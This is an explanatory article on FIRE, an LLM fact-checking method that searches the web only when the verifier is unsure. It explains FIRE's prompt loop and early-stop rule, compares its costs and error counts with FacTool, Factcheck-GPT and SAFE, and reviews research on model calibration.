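# FIRE: the fact-checking method by Zhuohan Xie, Preslav Nakov and colleagues that searches only when unsure

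## What problem does FIRE address, and how does it fit with Nakov's other tools?

FIRE, short for Fact-checking with Iterative Retrieval and Verification, is a method for checking whether a single factual statement is true. It is mainly used on statements written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model reads the statement and either gives a verdict or writes a web search query, and this repeats until it gives a verdict or reaches the search limit. Earlier fact-checkers mostly ran searches for every statement, even common knowledge. FIRE is meant to save the money and time spent on those searches.

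*FIRE* first appeared as a preprint in November 2024 (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024). Zhuohan Xie, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, led the work. His co-authors were Preslav Nakov, who chairs the university's department of natural language processing, Iryna Gurevych, Hasan Iqbal, Yuxia Wang, Rui Xing, Jiahui Geng and Dhruv Sahnan. The conference version (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2025) came out in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a companion volume to the main proceedings of a large computational linguistics conference.

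A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, which doesn't guarantee that what it writes is true. Its mistakes, called hallucinations, sound as fluent and confident as its correct statements. In *OpenFactCheck*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected answers from GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and ran an automatic checker over them. On three sets of open-ended questions, the checker rated between 89 and 94 percent of the claims true. A reader who looks up nine statements and finds them all correct has little reason to suspect the tenth. The estimate is rough, because the models date from 2023 and the checker made many mistakes on false claims.

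### From an answer to a verdict

Checking a long answer in one go works badly, because a single wrong date can sit inside three correct paragraphs. The usual remedy is to split the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one checkable piece of information. Take an invented answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower: "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris and opened in 1889. It is the most beautiful tower in Europe, and it was the tallest structure in the world until 1950." A fact-checker would treat it roughly like this:

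| Atomic claim | Worth checking? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. | Yes | True |
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | Yes | True |
| The Eiffel Tower is the most beautiful tower in Europe. | No, an opinion | None |
| The Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure in the world until 1950. | Yes | False |

The splitting step also replaces "it" with "the Eiffel Tower" so that each claim can be checked on its own. The next step drops opinions and other statements that make no factual claim. For each remaining claim, the system retrieves evidence, usually by web search, and a language model acting as verifier judges the claim against that evidence. Finally, the system combines the verdicts into a score. In this example, the last claim fails because New York's Chrysler Building overtook the Eiffel Tower around 1930, so two of the three checkable claims hold and the score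 is 67 percent.

FIRE covers only the middle of this process. It takes one atomic claim and returns True or False, so another program has to split the answer into claims beforehand and add up the verdicts afterwards. Xie and colleagues chose this part because earlier research had found it the hardest, and because retrieval and verification take most of the time and money.

In the Eiffel Tower example, any recent language model can confirm from its training that the tower is in Paris, so a search on that point costs money and is very unlikely to change the verdict. The claim about 1950 is a better candidate for a search.

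### Checkers that search a fixed amount

Xie and colleagues compare FIRE with three earlier fixed-search pipelines, which gather a preset amount of evidence for every claim before judging it.

*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) checks several kinds of output, including computer code, arithmetic and citations of scientific papers. It checks ordinary factual answers in five steps. ChatGPT first extracts claims of at most 15 words each. A model then writes two search queries per claim, and the program sends them to Google and collects the snippets, the short extracts shown with each search result. Finally, ChatGPT or GPT-4 reads the snippets, reasons about the claim and labels it true or false. The model writes both queries before any results come back, so it can't use the first result to improve the second query.

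Factcheck-GPT, an earlier system from Nakov's group, also generates all its search queries for a claim at once. It covers more of the fact-checking process than FacTool, from splitting an answer into claims to rewriting the answer with the errors corrected.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, is the method most similar to FIRE. It writes its search queries one at a time, so later queries can build on earlier results. But it runs the same number of searches for every claim and gives a verdict only after the last one.

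Xie and colleagues argue that this family of designs neglects a model's internal knowledge, meaning what the model can state from training without searching. They also object that these designs write all their search questions in advance, whereas people read a result and adjust. The second criticism applies to FacTool and Factcheck-GPT but hardly to SAFE. Compared with SAFE, FIRE adds the option to stop searching early or not search at all.

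Language models state false things with confidence, so a verifier that relies on its internal knowledge may repeat the error it should catch. Searching for every claim is expensive, but it always gives the verifier outside text to check against. Models can sometimes recognise their own errors, though. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 trick yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime, it got 65.5 percent wrong, but it could identify 87 percent of those mistakes when it went on to justify its answers. However, most of the questions were puzzles that a model can work through step by step, and doing so won't supply a fact missing from its training. FIRE relies on the verifier to tell which claims need outside facts.

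Searching only when unsure is worthwhile only if searching is expensive. Xie and colleagues put the cost of verifying one atomic claim with inexpensive services at about $0.02. The number comes from experiments by Wang and colleagues, who ran FacTool with GPT-3.5-Turbo, then a cheap OpenAI model, and a search service charging $0.001 per query. In one test they paid $14.70 to check 765 claims, of which $12.20 went on the language model. A long answer contains many claims, and the same team put the cost of checking 100 answers at around $30. These 2024 prices are now mainly of historical interest, but they explain why FIRE's designers set out to cut model calls as well as searches.

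### The rest of the toolkit

Before FIRE, Nakov had co-authored other factuality tools with overlapping teams at MBZUAI and elsewhere. These tools serve different purposes, and several provide something that FIRE lacks or needs.

Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, produced both a test set and the Factcheck-GPT pipeline. They break fact-checking into eight steps:

1. Split the answer into statements.
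2. Rewrite each statement so that it makes sense alone.
3. Pick out the claims worth checking.
4. Retrieve evidence.
5. Decide whether each piece of evidence supports, partly supports or refutes the claim, or is irrelevant to it.
6. Decide whether the claim needs correcting.
7. Correct it.
8. Put the answer back together.

Ten annotators from the research group labelled 94 ChatGPT answers in this way. The answers contained 678 claims, of which 661 were worth checking. The annotators found 159 of those false and could not settle another 30. The share of errors is far higher than in ordinary use because the team picked answers likely to contain mistakes. Labels for every step let a developer see where a checker goes wrong, for instance whether it failed to find the right evidence or misread evidence it had.

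The annotators could decide 439 of the 661 claims from the automatically retrieved evidence, but had to search by hand for the other 222. More than half of the retrieved evidence was irrelevant. The preset five passages per claim were therefore too many for some claims and too few for others, which is a decent argument for letting the number vary, as FIRE does. Xie and colleagues later used this test set to choose FIRE's settings.

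Researchers report results on such test sets as precision, recall and F1. For example, suppose a set contains ten false claims, and a checker labels fifteen claims False, eight of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of the checker's False labels that are correct: 8 out of 15, or 0.53.
- Recall is the share of the false claims that the checker found: 8 out of 10, or 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.53 × 0.80 / (0.53 + 0.80), or 0.64.

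The harmonic mean stays near the lower of precision and recall, so a checker can't get a high F1 by labeling every claim false. Researchers calculate F1 the same way for the True label, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

On Factcheck-Bench, Factcheck-GPT running on GPT-4 had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.80 on false claims, for an F1 of 0.63. No other system that Wang and colleagues tried did better on that label, though nearly half of the claims Factcheck-GPT labeled false were not false. On true claims its F1 was 0.79, lower than the 0.88 of a dummy program that always answers True. The dummy program catches no false claims, and its macro-F1 is 0.44 against 0.71 for Factcheck-GPT, so scores on the False label deserve the most attention. A university article, MBZUAI's *New resources for fact-checking LLMs presented at EMNLP* (2024), reports that some of the best checkers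 miss nearly 40 percent of false claims. That matches the web-searching version of FacTool's verifier on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had a recall of 0.62; Factcheck-GPT missed 20 percent.

OpenFactCheck is a framework for running and comparing checkers. Iqbal, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFactCheck*, describe three modules:

- ResponseEval checks a text that the user supplies. The user can mix parts from different systems, say Factcheck-GPT's claim splitter with FacTool's verifier.
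- LLMEval tests how factual a language model is, with 6,480 questions from seven existing datasets.
- CheckerEval tests the fact-checkers themselves against human labels and ranks them on accuracy, speed and cost.

OpenFactCheck became the basis of Hasan Iqbal's master's thesis under Nakov's supervision, according to MBZUAI's *Making LLM accuracy a matter of fact* (2025). Iqbal also co-authored FIRE, but he and his colleagues list three other systems as supported, FacTool, Factcheck-GPT and the older RARR, and cite FIRE only as related work. This may be partly because FIRE was still under submission. FIRE also fits awkwardly into OpenFactCheck, which runs a claim processor, a retriever and a verifier in that order, while FIRE alternates between retrieving and verifying. A developer could probably wrap FIRE as a plug-in, but it would have to serve as both retriever and verifier.

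Li, Han and colleagues (2024) designed Loki for journalists and content moderators, and it leaves the final judgment to the user. The program splits a text into claims, filters out vague or subjective ones, writes three queries per claim, retrieves evidence and marks it as supporting or refuting. The user sees an overall credibility percentage and can open each claim to read the sources behind it. Like FacTool, Loki writes its queries before searching, which lets it run many steps in parallel. Li and colleagues estimate that a whole check can ideally finish in the time of three model calls and one web query. A method that waits for one result before writing the next query loses some of that parallelism, at least within a single claim.

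*LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced a software framework for judging when not to trust a language model's text. The framework does no searching and relies on signals from the model that wrote the text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole passage. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus that product. If a claim consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the uncertainty is 0.64. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compares this score with many others, including a method that asks the model whether its own claim is true and uses the probability of the answer "True".

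These scores require little computation and no outside source. A known flaw is that a model may divide probability between two wordings of the same fact, which lowers the probability of each even when the fact itself is not in doubt. A model that has learned a popular falsehood will also assign it a high probability. Vashurin and colleagues see uncertainty scores as more general than fact-checkers, which usually depend on incomplete outside sources. FIRE falls between the two approaches because the verifier's confidence determines whether it searches. However, FIRE elicits that confidence through the wording of a prompt and does not compute any of LM-Polygraph's scores.

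UrduFactCheck, from May 2025, is the only tool here that came after FIRE and draws on it. Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues (2025) built it to check claims in Urdu, which has about 232 million speakers but less than 0.5 percent of online content. They name Loki, OpenFactCheck and FIRE as the frameworks they build on, but their program keeps separate modules for writing queries, retrieving evidence and giving verdicts instead of using FIRE's merged step. In one version, if an Urdu search returns fewer than a set number of snippets, five by default, the program translates the query and searches in English as well. This extra search depends only on the number of snippets, not on the verifier's confidence. FIRE's influence is clearer in the testing. Ahmad and colleagues translated three of the four datasets that Xie and colleagues had used, with the same numbers of true and false claims, and sorted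 their program's errors into the same nine types.

Nakov set out his own view of where such tools belong in a talk on 28 April 2025. The slides, Nakov (2025), *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe language models as "authoritative liars" and warn of fake user profiles, fake news sites and web pages planted to mislead other models. They list eight responses:

- alignment and safety work on the models
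- retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers
- larger models
- fact-checking
- detection of machine-written text
- checks on where content came from
- regulation
- teaching the public about AI

The slide credits the list to a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that Nakov wrote with many others. Fact-checking is one of the eight items, and even a perfect checker of single claims would not address most of the list. Later in the talk, for example, Nakov discussed propaganda, which can persuade through emotion without stating anything false.

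Nakov presented Factcheck-GPT, OpenFactCheck, Loki and LM-Polygraph in that talk, but the text of the slides does not mention FIRE. His recorded position on the method is the paper he co-authored. The public explanation came from its lead author, Xie, who told MBZUAI for *The cost of truth* (2025) that "many claims are simple enough that they don't require searches."

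## How does FIRE decide whether to search or give a verdict?

Xie and colleagues write FIRE's repeated choice between a verdict and another search as a function:

f(c, E, k) = a if the model is confident, or q if it is not

Here c is the atomic claim, E is the evidence collected so far, and k is the model's internal knowledge. The output is an answer a, which is True or False, or a query q. The program never handles k directly. The whole procedure goes like this:

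1. Start with E empty and the number of searches, n, at zero.
2. Send c and E to the model. If the reply is an answer, return it and stop.
3. If the reply is a query, run it on Google through a paid search service, which returns the snippets as a single string of text, e.
4. Add e to E, which gives the new evidence set E′ = E ∪ {e}. Add one to n.
5. If n is still below a limit N, go back to step 2. Otherwise send c and E with a different prompt, written f′, which allows only an answer.

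Neither the paper nor the front page of the code repository, mbzuai-nlp's *Fact-checking with Iterative Retrieval and Verification*, gives a value for N. With LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model, Xie and colleagues spent $2.27 on searches for 631 claims, at about $0.00105 per search. That is an average of about 3.4 searches per claim, so N must be at least four. Wang, Ma and Ni (2026), in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, reimplemented FIRE as a comparison system. They allowed five steps, kept the top three results per query, and let the model retry up to ten times if its reply was in the wrong format. They don't say whether five was the original setting. If it was, the worst case is five searches and six model calls for one claim, and each call is longer than the last because it includes all the evidence so far.

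The final prompt has no option for "not enough information", so FIRE labels a claim True or False even if five searches failed to settle it. The prompt also contains contradictory instructions to show reasoning and, later, to leave any reasoning out of the output.

### What "confident" means

FIRE lets the model judge whether it is confident enough to give a verdict, and doesn't compute a confidence score or compare one with a threshold. The model receives the claim under the heading STATEMENT and the evidence under the heading KNOWLEDGE. FIRE instructs it to reason step by step, to answer if the KNOWLEDGE lets it decide confidently, and otherwise to write one Google query that would bring in new information. The reply must contain either a field for the final answer or a field for a query. The program checks which field is present and has no other information about the model's confidence.

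The KNOWLEDGE is empty at the first step, so a verdict at that point rests entirely on the model's internal knowledge. The prompt doesn't mention internal knowledge, and a model that followed it literally would always search first, since an empty list can't support a confident decision. FIRE saves money because models don't follow the prompt literally.

Models seem to vary a lot in how loosely they apply FIRE's prompt. Search costs on Factcheck-Bench imply that, with the same prompt and claims, FIRE made about 0.7 searches per claim with OpenAI's cheap GPT-4o-mini, 1.2 with o1-preview, 2.2 with GPT-4o and 2.5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer who swaps models therefore also changes how readily FIRE searches, even if the settings stay the same.

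Xie and colleagues combine the confidence judgment, the query and the verdict in one step to keep costs low. They list this as a limitation and say that a separate confidence estimate would make the method more flexible and easier to interpret. If each claim had a score computed from token probabilities, as in LM-Polygraph, a developer could choose the cut-off.

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, built a checker along these lines. They measure certainty as the difference between the total probability of the tokens that mean True and the total for those that mean False. If the model gives 0.90 to True and 0.06 to False, its certainty is 0.84. When the two likeliest tokens mean the same verdict, they set the certainty to 1. They combine this with a consistency score. The model explains the claim twice,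 first assuming it is true and then assuming it is false, and a second model measures how far the explanations contradict each other. For example, someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will mention Canberra under either assumption. In one comparison, they kept FIRE's search module and changed only the signal that triggers a search, and macro-F1 rose on all three datasets.

MBZUAI's May 2025 article on FIRE gets some of this wrong. It says that FIRE classifies a claim as true when the model's confidence is above "a certain threshold." In the paper, FIRE has no threshold, and a confident model can answer either True or False. The article also says that FIRE stores what it finds to help with other claims from the same text, but in the paper, E starts empty for each claim. Xie and colleagues mention a memory bank for reusing earlier results, but only as future work.

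### Two invented examples

Suppose the claim is "The Danube flows into the Baltic Sea." The evidence set E is empty at this point. The model generates the reasoning that the Danube ends in the Black Sea and returns the verdict False, so FIRE finishes after one model call and no searches.

Suppose the claim is "The public library in Marrow Bay opened in 1962", about a made-up town. The model has no information about the library, so it writes the query "Marrow Bay public library opening year". The snippets give the library's opening hours and address. The model still can't decide, so it writes a nearly identical query, "year Marrow Bay public library opened". Further searches might return the same snippets until n reached N, so the program ends the loop when it detects the repetition.

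Xie and colleagues don't say what happens next, but FIRE has only one prompt that rules out another search, so presumably the model gets that final prompt and has to pick True or False. Its verdict on the library would be close to a guess, and nothing in the output would distinguish it from the verdict on the Danube.

Stopping early is therefore not the same as being confident in the answer. Rehman and Yeh (2026) make the same point in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* about a question-answering system that also chooses its own searches. That system can stop because the model is finished, because it has used up its budget, or because a safeguard caught a repeated query, and they warn that stopping "need not be a calibrated confidence event."

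### Catching repeated queries

In early trials, models kept writing near-identical queries even though the prompt asked for new information. Xie and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, the early stop, ends the loop after a set number of similar queries or search results in a row. This number is called the "window". To measure similarity, a small model called Sentence-BERT converts each query or result into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program compares the lists. A similarity of 0.9 or more, on a scale where 1 means identical, counts as a repeat. The second remedy, the diversity prompt, asks the model for more varied queries once it has started repeating itself.

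They tested both with GPT-4o-mini on the 631 claims in Factcheck-Bench:

| Window | Search cost | F1, true claims | F1, false claims | F1, false claims, with diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.29 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 3 | $0.36 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 4 | $0.39 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| No early stop | $0.44 | 0.87 | 0.67 | Not tested |

Stopping early with a window of two cut search costs by about a third. Xie and colleagues adopted it but left out the diversity prompt, which saved no searches and mostly lowered F1. The rise in F1 on false claims from 0.67 to 0.68 is too small to mean much, because the set has only 159 false claims and the early stop caught about five more of them. But there is no sign that stopping early did any harm, which makes sense if the searches it prevents would have returned the same snippets again.

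### Forcing the model to search

Xie and colleagues also noticed that models were sometimes confident without good reason. They tried three changes to the prompt, again with GPT-4o-mini on Factcheck-Bench and without the early stop.

"At Least One" tells the model to search whenever the KNOWLEDGE is empty. Search costs rose from $0.44 to $0.83, while F1 stayed at 0.67 on false claims and fell from 0.87 to 0.86 on true ones. Xie and colleagues take this as support for their view that most atomic claims are easy and that extra evidence can add noise. Recall changed more than F1. It rose from 0.74 to 0.78 on false claims, which means about six more were caught, and fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on true claims, which means about 14 more were wrongly rejected. Someone might reasonably pay the extra 40 cents if they mainly want to catch errors and have a person reviewing the flagged claims.

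"At Least Two" was meant to force a second search and scored worse, with an F1 of 0.64 on false claims. It probably didn't make the model search at least twice for every claim. Two searches for each of the 631 claims would have cost about $1.33, but the actual bill was $0.87, which covers 1.3 searches per claim. The rule was only a prompt instruction to search again if the model had just one piece of evidence. Since one search returns several snippets, the model may have treated a single search as enough.

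The third change, the "Inclusive" prompt, adds an instruction to be open-minded and avoid overconfidence. With this prompt, the model searched slightly less, at a cost of $0.42, and F1 fell by a point on both labels. Xie and colleagues kept the original prompt.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, give some independent support for not forcing searches. They checked 293 claims against small collections in which the right evidence was easy to find. Methods that could search again used two to nine times as many model calls as searching once, with no consistent gain in accuracy. Every test began with one search, though, so the results apply to second and third searches, not to whether the first can be skipped.

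### Written reasoning and confidence

GPT-4o-mini searches much less when it can write out its reasoning. On BingCheck, one of three further test sets, it settled most claims without a search when it could do this, but searched at least once for most claims when Xie and colleagues told it to output only the result. Across all three sets, which contain 559 claims, searches cost $0.20 with written reasoning and $0.59 without, or roughly 190 searches against 560. Written reasoning adds to the model cost because the model produces more text, but GPT-4o-mini saved more than that on searches, so the combined cost of the model and searches was $0.34 with reasoning and $0.66 without. For GPT-4o, searches cost about the same either way ($0.60 and $0.68), and reasoning raised the combined cost from $2.33 to $3.95.

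Xie and colleagues fairly describe this as reasoning making the model more confident, but greater confidence doesn't mean the model has become better at judging when to search. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and confidence can rise without accuracy rising too. Suppose a verifier answers 60 of 100 claims without searching and gets 57 right, or 95 percent. After a change to the prompt, it answers 90 without searching and gets 72 right, or 80 percent. It now looks more confident and costs less to run, but its answers without a search are less likely to be right.

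Written reasoning had mixed results in FIRE's experiments. With it, GPT-4o-mini's F1 on false claims rose from 0.62 to 0.70 on BingCheck, stayed about the same on FacTool-QA (0.58 to 0.59) and fell from 0.57 to 0.53 on FELM-WK. The models seemed most confident on FELM-WK and rarely searched there even without written reasoning, yet FIRE's F1 on false claims was lower than on the other two datasets. This was partly due to the dataset, since half of the errors that Xie and colleagues examined in FELM-WK came from vague claims, fragments that weren't claims, or labels that were probably wrong.

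Wang, Khalid and colleagues measured calibration on FELM-WK. They asked GPT-4o-mini for a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1, grouped the answers by confidence, and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap was 34 percentage points. FIRE does not have the model state its confidence as a number, so this is only indirect evidence about its decisions. The gap was 33 points with token probabilities alone and 23 with the consistency score. Replacing FIRE's prompt with a numerical threshold would therefore not fix poor calibration by itself.

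Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves calibration. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models became more confident when they reasoned before answering, especially when they were wrong. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident, while letting them search raised accuracy from 48.7 to 89.3 percent. But *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than ordinary ones in 33 of 36 comparisons, apparently because they explore alternatives and backtrack. GPT-4o-mini isn't trained that way, so the first two papers are probably more relevant to FIRE's main experiments. A newer reasoning model might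 do better as FIRE's verifier.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gives more direct evidence of how often confident verdicts are wrong. It tested a FIRE-style verifier that started with some retrieved passages and could either give a verdict or ask for a second round of retrieval. On 63 real-world claims, the verifier asked for more evidence on 16 and got 33 wrong overall. Even if all 16 of those verdicts were wrong, at least 17 of the 47 it gave straight away were wrong too.

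FIRE depends most on whether the model's confidence separates claims that need a search from claims that don't. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice medical questions. It measured how often a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On standard licensing-exam questions, the model's confidence scored 0.78, but retrieval added only 2.4 points to its accuracy. On specialist questions, retrieval raised accuracy from 14.8 to 26 percent, but confidence scored only 0.506. The model was close to guessing on those questions, so its confidence had little knowledge to reflect. Stronger models did not reliably fix the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96 percent of the licensing questions correctly, but its stated confidence scored only 0.54 on them.

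## How much does FIRE save, and does it stay as accurate?

Xie and colleagues compared FIRE with FacTool, Factcheck-GPT and SAFE on 559 test items labeled True or False. They ran every system on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI plans to shut both down on 14 January 2027, so the ratios between the systems' costs are now more useful than the dollar amounts.

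In their abstract, Xie and colleagues report that FIRE performs slightly better than the other systems, with model costs 7.6 times lower and search costs 16.5 times lower. Their tables support these claims, but the savings come from the runs with GPT-4o-mini, while the slightly better performance comes from the runs with GPT-4o.

### The test sets

| Test set | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
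| FacTool-QA | 177 | 56 | 233 |
| FELM-WK | 99 | 85 | 184 |
| BingCheck | 100 | 42 | 142 |
| All three | 376 | 183 | 559 |

FacTool-QA comes from Chern and colleagues, who split 50 ChatGPT answers into claims and did the labelling themselves. One of the false claims is that Ireland's obesity rate is 26.9 percent.

BingCheck comes from *Self-Checker* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which collected 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat. A program suggested claims and labels, and crowd workers corrected them. Xie and colleagues counted partially supported claims as true and dropped unsupported ones, which left 3,581 true claims and only 42 false ones. They kept all the false claims and sampled 100 of the true ones.

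FELM-WK is the world-knowledge part of the *FELM* dataset. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) divided ChatGPT's answers into sentences and had two annotators label each one. The annotators agreed 81.5 percent of the time on world knowledge, the lowest rate of the five subject areas.

The 184 FELM-WK items in FIRE's test appear to be whole answers rather than atomic claims. Chen and colleagues collected 184 world-knowledge answers, of which 85 (46.2 percent) contained an error, and both counts match the table above. The answers average about three sentences, and one wrong sentence makes the whole answer false. Xie and colleagues say only that they left the claims unsplit to preserve context.

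This probably explains an inconsistency in their results. They report a precision of 0.72 on FELM-WK for a dummy program that always answers True, which would mean that 72 percent of the items are true, but by their own count 54 percent are. The higher figure matches the share of individual sentences that are correct, 385 out of 532. The scores for FIRE and the other methods fit the 54 percent split, so the mistake seems to affect only the dummy programs.

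With the correct split between true and false items, a program that always answers False gets an F1 of 0.63 on false items, not the 0.44 in the paper. FIRE gets 0.63 with GPT-4o and 0.53 with GPT-4o-mini. The always-False program is useless, since it rejects all 99 correct answers, but it matches or beats FIRE on this measure, so F1 on the False label alone is clearly a poor guide on this test set.

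### Costs

These are the costs and running times for all 559 items:

| System | Model cost, GPT-4o-mini | Model cost, GPT-4o | Search cost, GPT-4o-mini | Search cost, GPT-4o | Hours, GPT-4o-mini | Hours, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | $1.49 | $24.76 | $3.67 | $3.67 | 2.34 | 2.92 |
| Factcheck-GPT | $1.28 | $21.41 | None | None | 4.09 | 4.25 |
| SAFE | $0.43 | $6.34 | $2.93 | $2.93 | 4.25 | 4.62 |
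| FIRE | $0.14 | $3.35 | $0.20 | $0.60 | 1.25 | 1.31 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the three rivals' model costs average $1.07, which is 7.6 times FIRE's $0.14. Search costs average $3.30, or 16.5 times FIRE's $0.20. The search average covers only FacTool and SAFE, because Factcheck-GPT collects web pages with its own program and has no search fees.

An average over three rivals depends heavily on which rivals are in it. SAFE has the lowest model cost of the three with either model and works most like FIRE, so it makes the closest comparison. The table below shows how many times more the rivals cost than FIRE:

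| Compared with FIRE | Model cost | Search cost | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rival, GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 16.5 | Not comparable |
| SAFE, GPT-4o-mini | 3.1 | 14.7 | 9.9 |
| Average rival, GPT-4o | 5.2 | 5.5 | Not comparable |
| SAFE, GPT-4o | 1.9 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

FIRE costs about a tenth as much as SAFE with GPT-4o-mini and a bit less than half as much with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o-mini, searches make up 87 percent of SAFE's cost, so skipping them removes most of it. The saving is smaller with GPT-4o because the model itself accounts for about two thirds of SAFE's cost, and because GPT-4o searches more often than GPT-4o-mini when it runs FIRE.

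Xie and colleagues chart how many items took each number of searches in FIRE, but they don't give averages. Based on their price of about $0.00105 per search, FIRE made an estimated 0.3 or so searches per item with GPT-4o-mini and about 1.0 with GPT-4o, while SAFE made 5.0. Five searches for each of the 559 items would cost $2.93, which matches the table's figure for SAFE.

The same calculation gives FacTool about six searches per item, although it writes only two queries per claim. It may have split the items into smaller claims first, especially the long FELM-WK answers. If so, part of FacTool's cost comes from a step that FIRE leaves to another program, and the 7.6 and 16.5 figures somewhat overstate FIRE's savings.

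At these prices, checking a million items with GPT-4o-mini would cost about $600 with FIRE, $6,000 with SAFE and $9,200 with FacTool. FacTool's cost per item is less than half of the $0.02 that Xie and colleagues quote for earlier systems, so some of FIRE's savings over those systems come from using a cheaper model rather than from skipping searches.

FIRE was also faster. With GPT-4o-mini, it took about 8 seconds per item, compared with 27 for SAFE. These timings are rough. When Xie and colleagues turned off FIRE's searches, the GPT-4o-mini run took slightly longer than it had with them (1.34 hours), presumably because OpenAI's servers responded more slowly that day.

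### Accuracy

Xie and colleagues base their claim that FIRE is "slightly better" on how often each system has the best score across 18 metrics: precision, recall and F1 for each of the two labels on each of the three test sets. FIRE with GPT-4o is best on seven and, by their count, SAFE with GPT-4o is best on six.

FIRE's seven leads are weak evidence that it performs better than SAFE. If ties count for both systems, SAFE also leads on seven metrics. Its count drops to six only if the comparison includes experimental variants of FIRE, one of which beats SAFE by 0.01 on a single metric. Six of FIRE's seven leads are on the True label, which matters less for a tool meant to catch errors. MBZUAI's article on FIRE describes the systems' performance as "similar", which fits the results better.

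Accuracy is easier to compare by counting mistakes. The counts below are approximate because they come from multiplying the published recall scores by the size of each test set.

| System | Model | False items missed (of 183) | True items rejected (of 376) | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | GPT-4o | 51 | 124 | 175 |
| FacTool | GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 164 | 198 |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4o | 61 | 99 | 160 |
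| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 107 | 174 |
| SAFE | GPT-4o | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| SAFE | GPT-4o-mini | 73 | 75 | 148 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | 69 | 47 | 116 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o-mini | 85 | 48 | 133 |

With GPT-4o, FIRE is about as accurate as SAFE and costs less than half as much.

With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE makes fewer mistakes than SAFE in total but misses more false claims. Nearly all of the extra misses come from FacTool-QA, where FIRE caught 59 percent of the 56 false claims and missed about 23, while SAFE caught 79 percent and missed about 12. Someone who uses a fact-checker to catch errors would notice that difference. The 7.6-fold and 16.5-fold savings come from these same runs.

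FIRE did better than SAFE on the other two sets. Its F1 on false items was 0.53 against SAFE's 0.51 on FELM-WK, and 0.70 against 0.64 on BingCheck. FIRE scored higher because it mislabeled fewer true items as false, 18 against 24 on FELM-WK and 9 against 19 on BingCheck. The two systems caught nearly the same number of false items. Each found about 37 of the 85 on FELM-WK, and on BingCheck FIRE found 28 of the 42 and SAFE found 29.

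A developer who can spend more than FIRE's 34 cents would probably benefit more from a better model than from more searches. SAFE with GPT-4o-mini cost $3.36 in total, and FIRE with GPT-4o cost $3.95. For the extra 59 cents, FIRE with GPT-4o missed slightly fewer false claims and rejected 28 fewer true ones.

Wrongly rejected claims would be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in these tests. False claims made up about 1 percent of BingCheck before Xie and colleagues removed most of the true ones, and 30 percent afterwards. If FIRE with GPT-4o-mini had checked the full set with the same error rates, it would have caught the same 28 false claims but also rejected about 320 true ones. More than nine in ten of its False labels would then have been wrong. SAFE would have rejected about 680 true claims.

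### Which model to run

Before this comparison, Xie and colleagues ran FIRE with nine models on the 631 claims of Factcheck-Bench:

| Model | Model cost | Search cost | F1, true claims | F1, false claims | Recall, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.19 | $0.44 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | $10.45 | $1.47 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| o1-preview | $145.66 | $0.80 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
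| o1-mini | $20.06 | $1.13 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | $0.56 | $0.85 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Opus | $48.64 | $1.43 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $13.21 | $1.63 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | $3.95 | $2.27 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | $1.84 | $1.22 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

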